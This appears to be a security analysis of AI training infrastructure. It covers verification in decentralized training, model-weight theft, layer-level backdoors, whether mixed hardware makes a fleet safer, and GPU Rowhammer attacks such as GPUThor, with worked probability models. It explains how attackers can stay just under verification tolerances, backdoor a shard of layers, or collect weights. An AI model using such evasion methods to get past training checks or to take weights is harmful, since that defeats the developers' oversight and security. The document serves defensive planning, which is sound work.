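Suppose two participants train for 10,000 steps and end up with different weights. Each has saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and sends the referee a hash of each one. The hashes agree up to step 4,200 and differ at step 4,300. Both participants repeat those 100 steps, this time sending a hash for every step, and the referee finds that they first disagree at step 4,237. They then compare hashes for each operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee recomputes only the first operation on which they disagree, and can prove who was wrong. To find the fault,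 each participant repeats about 1% of the original work.

Checking work by having a second participant repeat it requires honest participants to get exactly the same answer, down to the last bit. Gensyn's RepOps library achieves this by making every chip do additions in the same order. This slows training because a chip can't use the order that is fastest for it. Training a model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on an older T4. Two participants with A100s would therefore use about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs don't need a second participant, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the work itself.

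RepOps is still far from ready for a large run. In the published tests, each participant used a single Nvidia GPU and 32-bit numbers, while leading developers train on thousands of chips with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The referee will also accept a wrong answer if all the participants are dishonest.

### How much difference to tolerate

*DiFR* (2025) concludes that a checker can demand identical results if the hardware and software are fixed, but needs statistical tests when they vary. *TAO* (2025) proposes a separate error limit for each operation, which can be tighter than a single limit for the final result.

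An attacker can exploit any limit by staying just below it. Suppose a checker allows a gradient to differ by 0.1% of its length. An attacker who uses the whole allowance in the same direction for 10,000 steps moves the model by the equivalent of ten full gradients, and every step passes the check.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) offers a partial answer for the case where a protected CPU program checks the work of an ordinary GPU. The program checks randomly chosen steps and adds every difference to a running total, even those within the limit. If the total exceeds a fixed budget, the GPU fails the check.

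Suppose honest rounding uses a tenth of the allowance on average, and the checker examines 100 of the 10,000 steps. An honest GPU will use about 10 allowances in total across the checked steps, so the checker might set the budget at 20. An attacker who uses the full allowance at every step will exceed that budget after about 2,000 steps. To stay within it for the whole run, the attacker can use only about a fifth of the allowance on average, which reduces the total shift from ten gradients to two.

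Each added chip type can make the problem worse. If the operator sets one limit for the whole fleet, it has to cover the largest difference between honest machines of any two types, and an attacker on any machine can deviate by that much. Separate limits are safer, but four chip types need ten of them, one for each type compared with itself and one for each of the six pairs.

### Can a participant copy the model?

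In most open runs, every participant has a complete copy of the model. This doesn't matter if the organiser plans to publish the weights anyway, as with Covenant-72B. A company that wanted to sell access to the model would need another approach. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* names Pluralis as the main group that divides the model itself among participants.

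Pluralis-8B has 32 layers in seven groups. Outsiders could join only the five middle groups, where each node held four layers, an eighth of the total. Someone with several nodes could collect more, although Pluralis decided where each node went. If placement were random, an attacker would need about 11 admissions on average to get all five middle groups. They would then have 20 layers and could try to train replacements for the other 12.

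Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This is more accurate for the outside participants than for Pluralis, which ran nodes in all seven groups and stored each group's checkpoints in the cloud. Pluralis, or anyone who broke into its storage, could therefore have assembled the whole model.

Long and colleagues, also at Pluralis, proposed "unextractable" models in 2025 to stop participants from collecting a model's parts one by one. The software regularly changes the numbers on both sides of a boundary between participants so that the changes cancel out. For example, suppose one participant multiplies by 2 and the next by 3, so the model multiplies by 6. Later they multiply by 4 and 1.5, which still gives 6. A thief who combines the old 2 with the new 1.5 gets 3, so the stolen model doesn't work. The method would not stop someone who controlled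 a node in every group at the same time.

Dividing the model also makes the work harder to check. A participant with four layers can't run the whole model to see whether its neighbours have added a backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues needed only one middle group of layers to add a backdoor.

### What a professional operator can use

A developer that rents from several companies knows who they are and has contracts with them, so it doesn't need deposits or open admission rules. But it also relies on machines it can't fully inspect, so some of the methods used with strangers' machines would help.

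Pluralis's division of roles is the easiest to copy. A developer that owns some sites and rents others can average the updates and store the checkpoints on its own machines. It can also limit the size of each site's update and test the update on a separate copy of the model before accepting it, much as Gauntlet does. These tests are practical in low-communication training but would slow a synchronous run.

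Random recomputation also takes little extra computing, about 1% more if the developer repeats 1% of the work. A confirmed mismatch is useful whether the cause is an attacker or a faulty chip. The developer should repeat the work at another provider but on the same type of chip, with software that always adds in the same order. Using RepOps for everything would add much more computing. With its 67% overhead on the A100, a 54-day run would take 90 days.

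The robust averaging rules are less useful to such a developer. A run across two sites gains nothing from the median, because the median of two numbers is their average. Krum needs at least five sites to tolerate one bad site. A single cluster has enough workers for these rules, but an attacker who controls one worker may soon control most of them through shared credentials.

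## Does a mix of hardware make a fleet safer?

An attacker is less likely to bring down an entire mixed fleet at once than an entire uniform one, but more likely to find a way into some part of the mixed one. Variety therefore protects better against someone who wants to halt all of a developer's training than against a thief, who may need only one way in. If every kind of machine holds the model weights, variety can make theft easier.

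### The monoculture debate

*CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Geer, Bace and colleagues, is the best-known warning against uniform systems. It argued that Microsoft's dominance had left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks. A worm, a program that spreads by itself, could use one flaw in Windows to move through whole industries. The Blaster worm had infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers a month before the report came out. The report suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry. The trade group that published it included competitors of Microsoft, so the group had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

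Marcus Ranum, an early designer of firewalls, rejected the argument. In a 2010 exchange with him, Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report with six others, conceded much of Ranum's case. Schneier wrote that computers with the same operating system already differ in their settings, updates and networks, which is one reason worms never infect all of them. He added that variety is expensive, and that experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. He also noted that two or three products give very little variety compared with a natural population, yet each one is another target.

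Schneier's point about settings is weaker for a training fleet, because thousands of nodes start from the same software image and their settings differ little by accident. His point about expertise is stronger, because each new kind of accelerator brings its own firmware and security bulletins and multiplies the configurations that staff have to test. Banerjee and colleagues also say mixed hardware adds risk by giving attackers more ways to make chips leak data, but they don't measure the effect. Nobody appears to have compared break-ins at mixed and uniform training fleets, so any answer has to rely on calculation and on evidence from related fields.

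### Four platforms and a shared part

Call each kind of accelerator, together with its servers and firmware, a platform. Suppose a fleet has four platforms, and at any given moment each has a 10% chance of a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chances are

at least one platform open = 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

all four open = 0.1⁴ = 0.0001

or 34% and 0.01%. In a uniform fleet both figures are 10%, because one flaw opens everything. The expected share of machines exposed is 10% in both fleets. Variety doesn't reduce the average exposure, but it replaces a rare opening of the whole fleet with more frequent openings of a quarter of it.

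Real platforms share parts. A flaw in a shared part that exposes otherwise different machines at once is a common-mode flaw, like the 18-year-old one in EDK II. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared part has a flaw that opens every platform. The chances become

at least one platform open = 1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁴ = 0.38

all four open = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁴ = 0.05

and the expected share exposed rises to 14.5%, however many platforms there are.

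| Platforms | At least one open | All open | At least one open, with a shared part | All open, with a shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 23% | 6% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% | 38% | 5% |

With the shared part included, adding a second platform cuts the chance of total exposure from 14.5% to 6%. Adding two more cuts it by only one more percentage point, and no number of platforms can bring it below 5%. Each added platform also raises the chance of at least one opening. Schneier is therefore too pessimistic about total failure when he says that two products are little better than one, although a flaw in one of two equal platforms still exposes half the fleet.

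The effect of mixing hardware depends on the attacker's aim. A thief who can find the weights on any platform needs only one opening, so the four-platform fleet is 2.6 times as likely to lose them as the uniform one (38% against 14.5%). An attacker who wants to halt all training needs an opening in every platform, which is about a third as likely in the mixed fleet (5% against 14.5%). Stopping one particular run requires an opening only in the platform it uses, so mixing hardware doesn't make this harder, but it may let the developer restart the run on another platform. A synchronous run across all four platforms would be the worst arrangement, since an opening in any of them would be enough to stop or corrupt it.

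### Do different products fail independently?

The 0.01% figure assumes that a flaw in one platform makes a flaw in another no more likely. Knight and Leveson tested a similar assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). At the time, some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and deciding each answer by a vote among the versions.

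Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

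Some inputs were harder than others, and students who had not copied from one another made mistakes on the same hard cases. Variety still helped, because on about 92% of the inputs where any version was wrong, only one version was wrong.

Firmware engineers at different companies also face the same hard problems, such as checking a file's signature before trusting anything in the file, so they can make the same mistakes. An attacker who finds a mistake in one company's product will look for it in the others, which makes the products more likely to be compromised together.

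A small change to the model shows the effect. Suppose that a quarter of the time a new attack technique is in circulation that works on many designs. During those periods each platform has a 34% chance of an exploitable flaw, and the rest of the time it has a 2% chance, so the average is still 10%. Without the shared part, all four platforms are then open

0.25 × 0.34⁴ + 0.75 × 0.02⁴ = 0.0033

or 0.33% of the time, which is 33 times the earlier figure. The chance that at least one is open falls from 34% to 26%, because the flaws now tend to come together. A mixed fleet with connected flaws behaves more like a uniform one, for better and for worse.

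### Attacks on GPU memory

Between 2025 and 2026, a technique of this kind reached GPUs. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program opens one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip bits there. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to touch. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

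The single changed bit that ruined a model's accuracy on an Nvidia RTX A6000 came from the first such attack on a separate graphics card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, found only eight flips in that experiment. On 2 April 2026 two teams working independently published stronger attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, and a third attack, GPUBreach, followed the next day, according to Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. All three could turn an ordinary program on the GPU into full control of the server. In August, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, flipped thousands of times as many bits as the first attack and compared all five on the same type of card:

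| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte on an A6000 | Most serious result | Protection that had to be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Error correction |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the server | Error correction and the IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the server | Error correction |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the server | Error correction and the IOMMU |
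| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the server | None |

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes how the attack used the GPU's driver to get around the IOMMU's limits on access to the server's memory. The driver runs on the CPU with full privileges and trusts the GPU too much.

Nvidia's main advice after the first attack was to turn on error correction, which on these cards repairs one flipped bit in a group of 16 bytes and detects two. GPUThor caused so many flips that several sometimes fell in one group. Two flips make the GPU stop until someone resets it, which happened about once an hour on an A6000 with error correction on. Three flips can cause error correction to change the data to a wrong value without raising an error.

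The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that Lin and colleagues took over servers in this way on four types of card, but they tested only the A6000 with error correction on. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn error correction on. Its customers therefore lacked even the protection that would have stopped the four earlier attacks.

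**Which products are affected?** Researchers have caused bit flips on some, but not all, cards with GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 Nvidia cards from two generations and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, Nvidia's notice on GPUThor lists four workstation cards. Nvidia says a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, and it recommends its data-centre products for customers who need greater assurance.

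| Memory | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000; RTX 3060 | Flips |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, laptop version of the RTX 3080 | No flips |
| GDDR6X and GDDR7 | RTX 4090 and newer consumer cards | No flips |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | A30, A100 | No flips on the cards |
| HBM3 and HBM3e | H100, B200 and other recent training accelerators | Apparently untested |

A leading developer would not choose any of the affected cards for a large training run. The accelerators it would choose use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. Nvidia reports no bit flips on cards with HBM2e, according to The Next Web, and Tom's Hardware reports that researchers failed to compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. In 2025 Lin and colleagues said that the H100 was not currently affected, but they based this on its memory's built-in error correction rather than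 on a test. Nobody seems to have tried the published attacks on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's Instinct accelerators.

Olgun and Osseiran (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, caused bit flips in six HBM2 chips on laboratory boards, which give researchers direct control of the memory. HBM is therefore not inherently immune, and the lack of flips on the A30 and A100 shows only that the attacks tried so far don't work on them. Lin and colleagues argue that if someone did cause flips on an A100, three in one group could defeat its error correction. The number of flips researchers could cause on GPUs rose from eight on one card to more than 100,000 per gigabyte in about a year, so training accelerators that are safe now could quickly become vulnerable.

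These results support part of the case for variety. An operator with both A6000s and A100s could have kept using its A100s when GPUThor appeared. But the maker's name doesn't show which accelerators are vulnerable. The A10 and the A6000 use the same Nvidia chip and the same type of memory, yet only the A6000 showed flips. Lin and colleagues suspect that the memory chips have different built-in defences. Olgun and Osseiran also found large differences between HBM2 chips, and even between parts of one chip. An operator that records only the accelerator's model can't tell how much its memory chips differ in this way.

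Products with different names can also use the same kind of memory. AMD's bulletin on the first attack, *GPUHammer* (2025), lists dozens of its Radeon graphics cards as potentially relevant because they use GDDR6, though it reports no bit flips on them. If memory from one of the three main HBM suppliers had a serious weakness, a developer with accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon might find it in all four vendors' products, and new firmware could not replace the memory.

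### In series or side by side

Two different products can be arranged in series, where an attacker has to defeat both, or in parallel, where defeating either is enough. If each product has an independent 10% chance of an exploitable flaw, the attacker gets through 1% of the time in series and 19% of the time in parallel. Adding the 5% chance of a shared flaw raises these figures to 6% and 23%.

The SL5 draft pairs encryption devices from different suppliers in series on each link between sites, so an attacker has to defeat both. It also calls for varied suppliers in general, but servers from two makers usually run side by side, which doesn't add a second barrier.

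GPUThor gives a rare measurement of how much protection a second barrier, the IOMMU, adds to error correction. On the A6000 with error correction on, Lin and colleagues found 27 errors they could use to take control. Error correction detected 26 of them and stopped the GPU, but only after about ten milliseconds, which was long enough to take over the server when the IOMMU was off. With the IOMMU on, they demonstrated a takeover only with the one error that went undetected. They needed about four days to find usable errors and less than two minutes for the attack on the GPU's memory.

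The attacker's goal determines whether the four platforms are in series or in parallel. A thief who wants weights that every platform holds needs to defeat only one, so the platforms are in parallel. Someone who wants to halt all training has to defeat all four, so they are in series.

A developer can also put different chips in series to detect sabotage by comparing their results, as Microsoft's engineers did with new accelerators and an established type. If someone has tampered with the firmware or a software library for one type of chip, two nodes with that chip will give the same wrong answer, but a different maker's chip probably won't. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that such comparisons aren't completely reliable, because two separately written libraries can fail on the same hard input.

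### When variety helps

**Separate the platforms.** The model has so far assumed that an attacker who opens one platform stays there. In practice, nodes often share credentials, storage accounts and the network that reaches their BMCs. Let *r* be the chance that an intruder on at least one platform can reach all the rest. Without a common-mode flaw, all four fall with a chance of

0.0001 + 0.3438 × *r*

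where 0.3438 is the chance that some platforms are open but not all. This equals the uniform fleet's 10% when *r* is about 0.29. If an intruder can cross more often than that, the mixed fleet is more likely to fall completely than the uniform one. At *r* = 0.5, the chance is 17%.

To keep *r* low, each platform needs to be its own trust zone, a group of machines whose passwords, keys and management network give no access to other groups. An attacker who takes over a server with an old workstation card used for small experiments can then do little harm. But if that server can log in to the training cluster, GPUThor endangers the cluster even though the training accelerators are not vulnerable to it.

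Trust zones also let a developer choose where the weights go. If only one of the four platforms holds the most capable model, and intruders can't cross between zones, the chance of an opening that exposes it falls from 34% to 10%, the same as in a uniform fleet. The developer can pick the platform its staff know best, but the training run then depends on that platform. To reduce this dependence, the developer can keep an encrypted checkpoint on a second platform and release the key only if the first one fails. Engineers have to test the training software on the second platform beforehand, which they can do with a less valuable model.

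With four platforms, nearly all of the remaining 5% chance of total exposure came from the part they shared. Reducing the chance of a common-mode flaw from 5% to 2% would lower the chance of total exposure to about 2%, which adding platforms could not do. Before treating platforms as different, a developer should therefore check whether they share parts such as the UEFI's source code, the BMC software, the memory maker or the tools that distribute updates. If the developer can't avoid sharing a part, it should fix that part's flaws fastest and monitor it most closely.

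**Have enough people.** Each platform's 10% chance of a flaw depends on how quickly staff deal with problems. Suppose every platform has one serious flaw a year, and a security team that looks after a single platform takes 36.5 days to remove it. That platform is open 10% of the time. If the same team looks after four platforms and each fix takes four times as long, each platform is open 40% of the time. Leaving out the shared part again:

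| Fleet | At least one open | All open | Average share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, fixes in 36.5 days | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Four platforms, fixes in 36.5 days | 34% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Four platforms, fixes in 146 days | 87% | 2.6% | 40% |

The overstretched team's fleet is still less likely than the uniform one to be entirely open to attack, but some part of it is open most of the time. These figures illustrate Schneier's objection about expertise. The fourfold delay is probably too pessimistic where suppliers cause most of the wait, because a larger team can't make AMI or Supermicro publish a fix sooner.

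If four platforms all hold the weights, each could be open only 2.6% of the time for the weights to be no more exposed to theft than in the uniform fleet (1 − 0.974⁴ = 0.10). With one flaw a year on each platform, the developer would have to fix each flaw within nine and a half days. Firmware fixes often take months, so few developers could meet this standard on even one platform. Adding a platform because it is cheap or available can still give a developer some protection against a complete halt, but the most valuable weights should stay off the new machines until its staff can maintain them as well as the old ones.
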